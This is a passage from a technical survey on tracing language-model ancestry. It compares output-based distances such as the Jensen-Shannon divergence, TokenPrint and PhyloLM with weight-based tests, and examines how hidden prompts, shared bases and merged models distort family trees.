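The closest pair, Dolly v2 7B and Pythia-6.9B, is a correct match because Dolly is a fine-tuned version of Pythia-6.9B. But the largest gap in the tree separates the five small models from the three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, so the two Pythia models are in different groups. Pythia-160M is 0.124 from GPT-Neo-125M and 0.193 from Pythia-6.9B. Taking the square root of each JSD before clustering gives a tree of the same shape.

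Zhang and Yang suggest that larger models understand language better, which makes their predictions different from those of small models. The tree's separation of the Pythia models by size is an error if families are defined by name, but correct if they are defined by ancestry. The models have the same developer and design, but the developer trained each size separately, so none inherited weights from another.

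### Classifying pairs of models

Wu and colleagues tested whether they could identify related pairs of models, which avoids choosing where to cut a tree. They gave 600 prompts from six benchmarks to their 305 models and converted each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, a program that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They joined each model's lists and used a random projection to compress them into a short vector, which they call the model's DNA. They measured the distance between two models as the straight-line distance between their vectors.

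The test used 83 pairs of models with a relationship documented in Hugging Face's records and 83 random pairs, which were treated as unrelated. A classifier trained on 80% of these pairs had an AUC between 0.979 and 0.992 on the rest, depending on the embedding model. A classifier that used PhyloLM distances had an AUC of 0.788.

A rule that called two models related whenever they came from the same organisation found only 33% of the documented pairs, because most pairs were models from different organisations. The best classifier found 98%, so it was not simply recognising developers. With one of the embedding models, Wu and colleagues also tried prompts made of random words. These did slightly better than the benchmark questions (AUC 0.987 against 0.979), which suggests that prompts don't need to make sense to reveal a relationship.

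However, random pairs are fairly easy to reject, because two models drawn from 153 organisations will usually differ in developer, age and design. Few pairs will be difficult cases, such as separately trained models from one laboratory. Some random pairs may also be related in ways that nobody has documented. The test set had only about 33 pairs, although Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They also split the data by pair, so a popular base model could appear in both the training and test sets.

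Wu and colleagues then built a neighbour-joining tree and placed its root at the midpoint of the longest path. They judged the tree by how well it matched known history, such as the progression from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and the move from encoder-decoder designs to the decoder-only design of most current models. They also concluded from the branch lengths that Qwen and Gemma have evolved faster than Llama.

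Branch lengths are hard to read as a measure of how much the training changed. In the paper's fine-tuning experiment, training Llama 3 8B on ten mathematics examples moved it a distance of 0.69, and training it on 10,000 moved it only 0.80. Ten examples were enough to produce most of the movement, so a long branch could reflect a small amount of training.

The vectors may still help identify which model another was built from when documentation is incomplete. The developers of Vicuna 7B and Orca 2 13B state that they started from Llama but do not name the exact version in the model descriptions. Vicuna's vector lay among those of the Llama base models and Orca's among those of the Llama chat models, which suggests that they started from different Llama models. Confirming either starting point would require further evidence, such as a comparison of weights.

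### One set of distances, different scores

These studies use different definitions of success, and a method can pass one test while failing another:

| Test | Where it was used | Score if the distances contain no family information |
|---|---|---|
| Visual agreement with known families | Yax and colleagues; the model map; Wu and colleagues | No fixed value |
| Cophenetic correlation | Bruckner | Can still be close to 1 |
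| Nearest neighbour has the same label | Bruckner | About 9% in that collection |
| AUC for related and unrelated pairs | Wu and colleagues; Ritch | 0.5 |
| Adjusted Rand index after a cut | Bruckner | 0 |
| A single branch separates the exact family | Ritch | Close to 0 |

Ritch applied two of these tests to the same PhyloLM distances. The collection had 117 models from 34 documented lineages, including 83 parent-child pairs. When the two models in each unrelated pair came from different laboratories, the AUC was 0.912. Adding unrelated pairs from the same laboratory lowered it to 0.863. At a threshold that classified 1% of unrelated pairs as related, PhyloLM found 66% of the parent-child pairs in the first test and 62% in the second.

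The tree was much less accurate. For each model with descendants, Ritch checked whether one branch separated that model and all its descendants from all other models. Neighbour joining recovered 20 of these 49 families. A single outsider or missing descendant makes a family count as a failure. An AUC of 0.912 means that, on average, about nine in every 100 unrelated pairs are closer than a parent and its child.

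Ritch's measure, which compares weights instead of outputs, recovered 35 of the 49 families. This suggests that output distances lose some information about ancestry that the weights retain, though the weight-based measure did not give a complete tree either. The output distances also fitted a tree less well. On a scale where 0 is a perfect fit, groups of four models from one lineage averaged 0.27 with PhyloLM and 0.03 with the weight-based measure.

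Part of the difficulty is telling close relatives from distant ones within a lineage. PhyloLM placed siblings closer together than cousins in only 34% of 85 comparisons, about the one-third expected from guessing which of three pairs was closest. On open models from Yax and colleagues' original collection, it did so in 89% of 332 comparisons. Both figures are uncertain because many comparisons involve the same few lineages, but the difference shows how much a method's apparent accuracy can depend on the choice of models.

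## How do shared prompts distort the distances?

Every distance in a tree depends on the prompts as well as the models. Two unrelated models can look alike when a question has only one sensible answer. If a service adds instructions that the investigator never sees, copies of the same model can look different. The distances also depend on how the investigator combines answers to different prompts.

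### Pooling hides disagreement

In the earlier yes-or-no example, pooling the answers reduced the JSD from 1 bit on every probe to 0. Pooling over the same prompts can lower the JSD in this way but never raise it. Let Pᵢ and Qᵢ be the two models' output distributions on prompt i, and let wᵢ be the share of answers that come from that prompt. Then:

JSD(Σ wᵢPᵢ, Σ wᵢQᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ JSD(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

This property is joint convexity. It follows from the log-sum inequality, which holds for any positive numbers aᵢ and bᵢ:

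Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ) ≥ (Σ aᵢ) log(Σ aᵢ / Σ bᵢ)

For a single answer y, let aᵢ = wᵢpᵢ(y) and bᵢ = wᵢmᵢ(y), where mᵢ is the midpoint of the two models on prompt i. Summing the inequality over all answers shows that the divergence of the pooled P from the pooled midpoint is at most the weighted average of the per-prompt divergences. The same holds for Q, and therefore for the JSD, which is the average of the two divergences.

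The loss from pooling depends on how easily the prompt can be inferred from the answer. If one prompt asks for a colour and the other for an animal, pooling loses almost nothing, because a reader can tell from the answer which question the model received. The loss is greatest when the answers are yes or no, multiple-choice letters or numbers, because the same answer fits many prompts.

The inequality also requires both models to be given the same mix of prompts. Suppose 60% of one copy's answers are colours and 40% are animals, while another copy of the same model has the opposite mix. Their pooled JSD is 0.029 bits, nearly three times the divergence between the invented models A and B, although the copies have the same output distribution for each prompt.

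Bruckner avoided both problems by averaging over separate probes. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, did the same across 96 questions when comparing different companies' copies of one model. Someone who has a log of answers without the prompts has to pool the answers, so a small distance calculated from such a log is weak evidence of similarity.

### Prompts that leave little choice

If two models both give the same answer with a probability of at least 0.99, their JSD is at most 0.01 bits, even if they are unrelated. The JSD in bits never exceeds the total variation distance, which is at most 0.01 for these models. A question such as "What is the capital of France?" can therefore make unrelated models look as close as A and B.

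Adding questions that all the models answer identically lowers the heights in the tree without changing its shape. If 30 of 40 probes have a JSD of 0 for every pair, each pair's mean JSD is a quarter of what the other ten probes alone would give, and its Jensen-Shannon distance is half what they would give. An investigator who took a threshold from a different set of probes could then mistake unrelated models for related ones. Probes on which no two models agree push all the distances towards the maximum.

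A useful prompt has several plausible answers whose relative probabilities are similar in related models but not in unrelated ones. High entropy alone does not make a prompt useful, as the DNA models with nearly flat distributions showed.

Parikh tested how much the choice of questions matters, using one-word answers from 94 models to prompts such as "Name a smell". Parikh built a set of questions by repeatedly adding the one that most helped to identify the right model, then scored the set on held-out answers. Ten selected questions, each asked twice, identified the exact model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. But when questions were selected separately on two halves of the data, only four of the first ten were the same, those asking for a bird, a dessert, a landmark and a reptile. Selecting questions to recognise families might also give a different set, because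 a question that related models answer differently helps to identify each model but makes their relationship harder to detect.

### Unrelated models give similar answers to open questions

Models can give similar answers even to open-ended prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 42 models' responses to 30 queries, each worded five ways, using an embedding model to score similarity in meaning. The average similarity was 0.821 for responses to the same wording and 0.781 across different wordings of the same query, so rephrasing made little difference.

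Much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models. Responses to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, while responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas scored between 0.70 and 0.72. Some convergence remained after allowing for the shared prompt, since pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

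Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline, so the agreement may come from a common culture rather than from anything passed between the models.

A JSD tree would reflect this agreement only if the investigator counted all river metaphors as one answer. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared meaning and wording directly, using 18 models and 279 open-ended prompts. They scored each feature as:

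N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

A score of 1 means two models' responses to a prompt are as alike as two responses from one model, and a score of 0 means they are no more alike than responses paired at random from all prompts and models.

| Feature | Normalised similarity |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, by embedding | 0.905 |
| Longest shared sequence of words (ROUGE-L) | 0.505 |
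| Shared short phrases (BLEU) | 0.341 |
| How the response opens | 0.115 |
| How the response closes | 0.101 |

Models tend to say similar things in different words, which favours a measure like the JSD that counts exact answers. Wording remains at least as good a guide to the differences between models in recent releases. In five model families, the embedding distance between models fell by 10.0% from 2024 to 2026, but the difference in how they end their responses rose by 169%. The cause is unclear because model sizes and designs changed too.

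Distinctive wording and formatting may be better evidence of who fine-tuned a model than of the weights it started from. When Qiu and colleagues followed two training pipelines, many differences in openings and formatting became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning.

Asking for several answers may also help. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) asked models for ranked lists and found that they kept returning a small common set of concepts for narrow prompts. For broad prompts, models often gave a familiar default first, but repeated probing brought out stable alternatives that differed between models.

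### A prompt that moves every model

In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measured how changing prompts affects 552 models with public weights. They used 10,000 prompt-response pairs from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. As in the earlier map of 1,018 models, they represented each model as a point whose coordinates were log-probabilities, in this case those the model gave to the dataset's responses. They then altered every prompt in three ways: by adding "Let's think step by step.", by repeating the prompt, and by doing both.

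On their plot, the models move in broadly similar directions. Making both edits also shifts a model by nearly the sum of the separate shifts. For the median model, that sum differed from the combined shift by 6.2% of the distance between the model's final position and the average unaltered model. The change in a model's average log-probability after both edits correlated at 0.987 with the sum of the separate changes. Tests on two other datasets, with 100 models each, gave median errors of 8.3% and 6.1%.

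These figures show that the edits combine predictably within each model, but they don't show that every model moves by the same amount. We can't determine this from the plot either, because it shows only movement within the plane defined by the average shifts.

If a new prompt did move every model by exactly the same amount in these coordinates, the distances between them would not change. The JSD does not have this property. Suppose an added instruction makes "7" ten times as likely relative to every other answer, in both A and C. A's probabilities for "7", "3" and something else change from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. C's change from 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 to 0.53, 0.11 and 0.37. The divergences are:

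| Pair | JSD (bits) |
|---|---|
| A and C, neither with the instruction | 0.365 |
| A and C, both with the instruction | 0.212 |
| A without the instruction and A with it | 0.095 |
| A without the instruction and C with it | 0.079 |

The shared instruction brings A and C closer together, and a stronger one would bring them closer still. If it made "7" 100 times as likely, the JSD between A and C would be only 0.034 bits. An instruction that only some endpoints receive can cause more serious errors. In the last two rows, plain A is closer to the altered C than to an altered copy of itself, so a tree built from those three endpoints would pair the wrong models.

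### How much hidden prompts change a model

Hidden instructions are common on commercial services. Parikh cites an audit called AgentProv, which found that 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints for open-weight models departed from the official chat template, the markers that software puts around a user's message. Some of these endpoints had added system prompts.

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads, so the bill can reveal added text. For the question "What is today's date?", Parikh paid for 12 input tokens with GPT-4o, 243 with Palmyra X5 and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Palmyra X5 closely matched Qwen3-235B in Bruckner's data, and Parikh found the same match. The added text makes this match harder to interpret, because it could have moved Palmyra's answers towards Qwen's or away from them.

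The effect of a system prompt depends heavily on the task. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, gave models from four developers three system prompts for each kind of task. The choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in output similarity on average. It explained 42.9% on math word problems, where models can lay out the steps in many ways, but only 1.7% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark whose questions often have one standard answer.

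A model's outputs contain evidence about both the model and the prompt. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) identified the model behind a conversation with 98% accuracy, and distinguished between two system prompts on the same model with an average accuracy of 91.4%. A plain JSD combines both kinds of difference in one number.

Parikh measured the damage to identification more directly. Fourteen models answered with no system prompt, with "You are a helpful assistant." and with "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." Parikh then tried to pick each one out of 94 models, using reference answers collected without a system prompt:

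| Questions and answers per question | No system prompt | Helpful assistant | Ava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 2 answers | 66% | 60% | 56% |
| 20 questions, 2 answers | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 31 questions, 2 answers | 98% | 89% | 86% |
| 31 questions, 4 answers | 100% | 94% | 91% |

These short prompts weakened identification but did not prevent it. Tests for exact equality between two distributions are more fragile. Parikh reports AgentProv results in which an added prompt made Gao and colleagues' equality test reject honest models 67% of the time. Family trees are probably more fragile than identification but less fragile than equality tests, because relatives resemble each other less than copies do, but Parikh's experiment did not test them.

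### Remedies when the investigator controls the prompt

Investigators who can run the models themselves can avoid the problem of hidden text by using identical, fully known prompts. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) sent 250 probes to 32 open-weight models as raw text, without any chat template. Yax and colleagues kept chat models in a separate tree because they could not control the full input. Even with identical prompts, a question can determine its answer, so the choice of probes still matters.

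Another option is to subtract the log-probability that a model gives a response without the prompt. Oyama and colleagues calculated log p(y | x) − log p(y) for each prompt x and response y, estimating the second term by leaving the user's message empty. In some cases, the resulting map more clearly grouped models trained on the same data. That helps to find shared training data, but it could mislead a search for shared ancestry, because models built from different base models may have been fine-tuned on the same dataset.

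In principle, the subtraction could also cancel a hidden prompt, if the hidden text changed the log-probability of a response by the same amount with and without the user's message. The near-additive shifts make this plausible for some edits, but Oyama and colleagues tested only two edits, and neither was a hidden system prompt. The method also needs the probability of a supplied response, which many commercial services do not return.

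*TokenPrint* scores two models by how much their 20 highest-ranked tokens overlap after each probe, using rankings read from a late layer of the network. To estimate how much of this overlap comes from general vocabulary, it compares one model's tokens for one probe with the other model's tokens for a different probe. It averages the overlap across 200 such mismatches and subtracts this baseline from the score. The baseline was 0.089 for pairs of models with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for other pairs.

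The correction lowered the average score of models with no documented relationship from 0.22 to 0.17, but did not make relatives easier to recognise. The AUC for separating pairs in the same lineage group from other pairs fell from 0.859 to 0.847. Mismatched probes can correct for words that a model favours everywhere, but not for agreement caused by the question, because the two models are answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same objection to judging homogeneity against responses to unrelated prompts. For one-word answers the baseline would be nearly useless, since "Name a bird" and "Name a dessert" give a JSD close to 1 bit for any pair of models. A better baseline is the distance between unrelated models answering the same probe.

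### Remedies when the prompt is hidden

An investigator who cannot see a hidden prompt may be able to replace it, because on many services a customer's system prompt replaces the provider's default. Bruckner sent every model the same system prompt, which asked for a one-word answer. Parikh found that one endpoint for Kimi K2.5 charged for 19 more input tokens than other providers of the same model, but only one more when the request included a system prompt. At two other endpoints, surpluses of 12 and 79 tokens remained even with a system prompt.

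Token counts can therefore show whether the replacement worked and which endpoints need caution. In Parikh's audit, 19 of 95 endpoints charged for more input tokens than others serving the same model, and 15 of those 19 still matched the model they advertised. But a provider may also add text without charging for it. Four models in the GPT-5 series gave the current date correctly, although Parikh paid only for the tokens in the question.

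Using many varied probes makes the result depend less on any one question, but it does not remove the effect of a hidden prompt that precedes all of them. Chen and colleagues improved their detection of copied system prompts by choosing questions whose answers changed most with the system prompt. Detecting ancestry requires questions whose answers change little with the system prompt, but those answers are often standard ones that every model gives. The best probes would produce answers that differ widely between models and little between system prompts. An investigator can check for this on open-weight models before querying a closed service.

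Each prompt also needs enough answers, even when the prompts are varied. Oyama and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of responses, their log-probability distance is most precise with one response to each of many prompts. This does not carry over to a JSD estimated from counts. With one answer to each of 40 prompts, Parikh identified the right model 92% of the time by picking the model most likely to have produced the answers, but only 65% by picking the one with the smallest Jensen-Shannon distance.

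If a hidden prompt remains, the investigator can estimate how much difference it might explain by running the suspected relative under a range of plausible system prompts and measuring how far its answers move from its unprompted ones. In the invented example, one instruction moves A by 0.095 bits. An endpoint 0.079 bits from A could therefore be A with a hidden prompt, but it could also be C, and the investigator could not tell which from that distance alone.

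## Can the method tell parent, sibling and stranger apart when models share a base?

A shared base model can make distances misleading even when the prompts are controlled. Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than its original training did, so models built from the same base tend to stay close to it and to each other, whatever they were tuned to do. This closeness helps an investigator find a family of models but makes it hard to tell which model descends from which.

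### How far fine-tuning moves a model

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions further trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers calculated the JSD between the base and tuned models' next-token distributions at every position in the tuned models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. The JSD was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers, changed a much larger share of positions.

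The average change was largest at the start of a response. One-word probes may therefore show the effects of fine-tuning more clearly than an average over long texts. That would help distinguish siblings but make the family harder to recognise.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared fine-tuning with other kinds of change. They used the model map's estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, on the same 10,000 passages:

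| Difference between the two models | Typical divergence (bits per byte of text) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Random seed | About 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Size, with the same training data | 0.15–1.7 |
| Random pair of the same type, such as Llama 2 | 0.95 |
| Random pair of any type | 2.2 |

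The median divergence between a base model and its fine-tuned version is 0.40, measured over 66 pairs. These divergences behave like squared distances, so if two developers change the same base in unrelated directions, the siblings should be about 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 apart. That is well below the 2.2 for a random pair, so the method can distinguish most strangers from siblings. Parents and siblings are harder to tell apart. Two lightly tuned siblings, each 0.1 from their base, would be only 0.2 apart, which is closer than a typical child is to its parent.

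The random-seed figure comes from seven versions of a small Pythia model that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights, so they share no ancestry. They were still about four times closer to each other than a fine-tuned model typically is to its base. Both the training data and the test passages came from the Pile, so the versions might agree less on other kinds of text.

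The quantization figures are surprisingly high and don't match results from other measures. Using PhyloLM, the distance based on short continuations, Ritch found that an 8-bit copy was only 0.044 from its original, compared with a median of 0.249 for fine-tuned models. Kishino and colleagues also found that 8-bit quantization moved models of the same type in almost the same direction, which suggests a systematic effect rather than random rounding errors. Comparing models at the same precision is safest.

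None of these values can serve as a threshold for the JSD. Over an average passage of 972 bytes, 0.40 bits per byte adds up to about 390 bits, while the JSD cannot exceed 1 bit.

### A direct test of the JSD

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, checked whether the JSD could identify models that shared weights. They calculated it from next-token distributions on Wikipedia text. All the models had the design of Llama 2 7B, and these are their results for Llama 2 7B itself, where a more negative number means a smaller divergence:

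| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Shared ancestry? | Logarithm of the JSD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | No | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 |
| Code Llama | Yes | −10.62 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | −10.40 |
| Orca 2 | Yes | −10.34 |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | −8.38 |

The model closest to Llama 2 was Llama 1, which Meta trained separately. When each of the four relatives was paired with each of the four strangers, the relative was closer to Llama 2 in only seven of the 16 pairs. Random guessing would get eight right on average. The values are much smaller than the JSDs Zhang and Yang published, so they may include a scaling factor, but a constant factor would not change the ranking.

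This was a hard test, because the strangers had the same design as Llama 2 and some had probably learned from similar web text. Some relatives had also changed a lot. Llemma, for example, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The random pairs used in some earlier tests were easier to reject.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random weights. At four checkpoints, the logarithm of their JSD was between −11.81 and −11.03, lower than for any of Llama 2's relatives. The comparison is loose because the OLMo models were early in training and belong to a different family. But it agrees with the random-seed result that models trained on the same data can have a lower JSD than a parent and child.

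### The TokenPrint ladder

*TokenPrint* (August 2026) measured how similarity varies with the kind of relationship between models. Wu and colleagues gave 250 probes to 32 open-weight models and compared each pair of models by their 20 highest-ranked tokens on each probe. They scored each probe by Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share 13 of their 20 tokens score 13/27, or 0.48, and two that share seven score 7/33, or 0.21. Unlike the JSD, this score ignores the tokens' probabilities.

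| Relationship | Pairs | Raw similarity | After correcting for shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One model fine-tuned from the other | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Different size within one lineage group | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None documented | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The first row compares three Pythia models of different sizes, which were more alike on average than the models that shared weights.

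The top two rows have only three pairs each, and their order depends on which pairs are included. The second row's three pairs, each a DeepSeek-R1 distillation and its base, scored 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. Qwen2.5-32B and its chat version, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 0.81. The pair counts show that Wu and colleagues put this pair in the "different size" row, although the two models are the same size and one descends from the other. Moving it to the second row would raise that row's average to 0.50, above that of the Pythia models. Shared data therefore does not always make models more alike than shared weights do, but heavy retraining can leave a child less like its parent than two models trained separately on the same text are like each other.

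Shared data also has an effect outside the Pythia family. Wu and colleagues compared the Pythia models with others trained on the Pile, using the final output and correcting for shared vocabulary. GPT-NeoX-20B, from a separate project at the same organisation, and RWKV-4, which has a different kind of architecture, both scored 0.43, the same as the Pythia models scored with each other. Cerebras-GPT, which has a different developer and tokenizer, scored 0.35. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

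Shared knowledge of the answers does not explain this similarity. Two Pythia models had a corrected score of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, when the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual probes.

GPT-2 and OPT, which different companies trained on overlapping web data, had a raw score of 0.40, almost the same as the average for a fine-tuned model and its base. Wu and colleagues also give a short proof that if two different histories produce the same outputs, no score based only on those outputs can distinguish them. This applies to the JSD too. The GPT-2 and OPT result is weaker evidence, because two pairs can have the same score without having the same outputs, so a different measure of those outputs might still separate the pairs.

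### Finding the neighbourhood but missing the parent

Wu and colleagues then tested whether their score could find the base of five DeepSeek-R1 distillations. DeepSeek had named the true base of each, and there were 33 candidates:

| Student | True base | Closest candidate | Rank of true base |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (0.57) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.58) | 2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (0.29) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.32) | 2 |
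| R1-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | 1 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B (0.46) | R1-Qwen-32B (0.47) | 2 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.26) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.27) | 2 |

Every student's true base ranked first or second, which would happen by chance 6% of the time for any one student. It ranked first for only one student. Two others were closest to a sibling, the Instruct model that the developer had tuned from the same base.

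Ranking candidates worked better here than a fixed threshold would have. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.29 with its child, so any threshold low enough to count the two as related would also count GPT-2 and OPT as relatives.

When Wu and colleagues removed each student's base, its Instruct version and the other distillations from the candidates, the leading candidate was less than 1% ahead of the next in four of the five cases. A small lead could therefore indicate that no close relative is among the candidates. But the leads for R1-Qwen-32B and R1-Qwen-14B were also only about 2% in the full ranking, which included the true base.

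The JSD might do worse than TokenPrint at this task. For 26 of the models, Wu and colleagues also calculated the Bhattacharyya overlap, which, like the JSD, uses the tokens' probabilities. It separated pairs in the same lineage group from other pairs with an AUC of 0.765, compared with 0.942 for top-token overlap. Only one search for a base could be run with both measures, and both ranked the right model first.

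One possible explanation is that fine-tuning often makes a model more confident without changing which tokens rank highest. In the earlier example, halving model A's temperature moved its output distribution 0.054 bits from the original. The order of its answers stayed the same, so TokenPrint would treat the two versions as identical.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tested three-generation chains of models and found that models were less similar to their grandparents than to their parents, though both could still be separated from unrelated models. Token similarity worked best for identifying parents, while similarity of meaning worked better for grandparents. A measure that counts exact answers, such as the JSD, may therefore be less useful for finding distant ancestors.

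### Living ancestors

Suppose a base model M has two children, X and Y, each 0.04 bits from it. If their developers changed M in unrelated directions, X and Y are 0.08 bits apart. A linkage tree joins M to one of its children, say X, and adds Y later, so M and X look like siblings and Y looks like a more distant relative.

Neighbour joining also places M at the tip of a branch, as it did with Mistral 7B in the tree of Yax and colleagues. But M's branch has a length of (0.04 + 0.04 − 0.08)/2 = 0, which puts M at the fork between X and Y. An investigator could therefore look for very short branches to find ancestors among the models being compared. Sampling error can make these branches harder to spot by lengthening them. If it adds 0.024 bits to every divergence, M's branch becomes 0.012 long and each child's becomes 0.052.

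A minimum spanning tree places ancestors more naturally because it links the models directly to each other, using the links with the smallest total distance. M can then sit between X and Y instead of at a tip.

### Direction

None of these trees can show which model came first. In the example, the distances would be the same if M were the parent of both X and Y, if X were the parent of M and the grandparent of Y, or if Y were the parent of M and the grandparent of X.

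Ritch tested how often two descendants on different branches were further from each other than either was from their known common ancestor. With PhyloLM distances, this was true for 66.7% of 450 groups of three in one collection and 67.9% of 165 in another. A random guess at which of the three distances was largest would be right a third of the time.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* gets direction from the models' probabilities by using a measure that is not symmetric. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and the model's descendants tend to inherit the increase. The investigator needs examples from every task that might have been used in the family. For each task, the method subtracts the possible parent's average log-probability per token from the possible child's. It then scores the link as:

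score = largest difference − the larger of (second-largest difference, size of the most negative difference)

A true parent and child should differ only on the task used to train the child. Suppose the child is 0.30 higher on mathematics, 0.02 higher on summaries and 0.01 lower on translation. The score is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. With the roles reversed, the differences change sign and the score is 0.01 − 0.30 = −0.29, so the method selects the first direction. If the supposed parent is a grandparent, two tasks should show large increases, which also lowers the score.

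The researchers tested this on 25 small family trees they had built, and gave the method the root of each tree. It chose the right parent for 74% of models when the probes were actual training examples, but only 56% when they were similar examples the models had not seen. A minimum spanning tree scored 62% and 51% respectively, using as distance the share of predictions on which two models' top choices differed. That share is the same as the mean JSD at zero temperature, so these scores are fairly direct evidence of how well a JSD tree can find parents when the root is known. A baseline that assumed every model came directly from the root scored 32%.

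The better method needs the probabilities a model assigns to supplied texts and knowledge of the training tasks. An outsider investigating a commercial model will often have neither.

### Merged models

Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging their weights, so one model can have two or more parents. Ritch averaged the base and Instruct versions of Qwen3-1.7B. By Ritch's weight-based distance, the parents were 0.287 apart and the merged model was between 0.143 and 0.146 from each, almost exactly halfway. A common ancestor might also be halfway between them, so a tree could easily show the merged model as the parent of the two models it was made from.

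Merged models also produce outputs similar to their parents'. Across 32 pairs of a merged model and one of its parents, the median PhyloLM distance was 0.219, slightly less than for fine-tuned models.

An ordinary tree can show only one parent per model, so researchers often deal with merged models, which have several, before they build the tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* excludes them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the parent with the most downloads. This prevents merged models from being counted several times, but download counts are not evidence of which parent contributed more.

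A network diagram can show conflicting relationships that a tree has to leave out. Ritch tried NeighborNet, which builds such networks, on the collection with 49 known families. It recovered 19 families from PhyloLM distances, compared with 20 for neighbour joining, and 40 from the weight-based distance, compared with 35. The network therefore helped only when the distances contained enough information about ancestry.

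### What release dates add

A model cannot descend from one that did not yet exist, so release dates can rule out some candidates. DeepSeek released its R1 distillations in January 2025, three months before Alibaba released Qwen3. That makes Qwen3-0.6B an unlikely parent for R1-Qwen-1.5B, even though the two had the highest similarity. Size can also help, because ordinary fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters. R1-Qwen-32B is therefore unlikely to be the parent of R1-Qwen-14B.

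Removing these two candidates would put the true base first for three of the five students instead of one. It would not correct the other two errors, because the Instruct models were the right size and came out before the students.

Release dates cannot prove that one model descends from another. Two siblings released several months apart can look like parent and child, and a developer may have trained a model long before releasing it.

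### What a comparison of weights adds

Weights can provide much stronger evidence of shared ancestry. Each layer of a model contains many hidden units, and reordering them does not change the output as long as their connections move with them. Random initialisation puts the units in an arbitrary order, which fine-tuning normally preserves. Zhu and colleagues match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models started from the same weights, units tend to match those in the same position. If they started from different random weights, the matches are in random order.

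This test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models, including the four relatives of Llama 2 that the JSD had failed to separate from strangers. The probability of such well-ordered matches arising by chance was too small for the software to represent. For the four strangers, that probability was between 0.16 and 0.60.

Comparing weights also distinguishes a shared base from a shared developer. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found weight similarity scores of at least 0.997 for models with a shared base and at most 0.930 for other models from the same series. Distinguishing models in the same series from independent ones was harder, with an AUC of 0.850. Ritch obtained only 0.770 when repeating that test.

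To find which of two related models is the parent, *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares their weights with those of a third relative. Measured from a parent's weights, two children usually lie in unrelated directions, about 90 degrees apart. Measured from one child's weights, its parent and sibling are only 45 degrees apart if both children changed by the same amount. The model with the wider angle is therefore more likely to be the parent, but this rule can fail if one child changed much less than the other.

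On 176 models from 16 families, the method chose the right parent in 95.3% of decisions. It also separated parent-child pairs from sibling pairs with an AUC of 0.898. The relationships used as ground truth came from Hugging Face's records, so some may be wrong.

The same angles could be calculated from Jensen-Shannon distances, because these can be represented as straight-line distances between points. Ritch's test of whether the parent falls in the middle is similar, since the longest side of a triangle is opposite its widest angle. It succeeded about 67% of the time, which suggests that outputs are a less reliable guide to direction than weights, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

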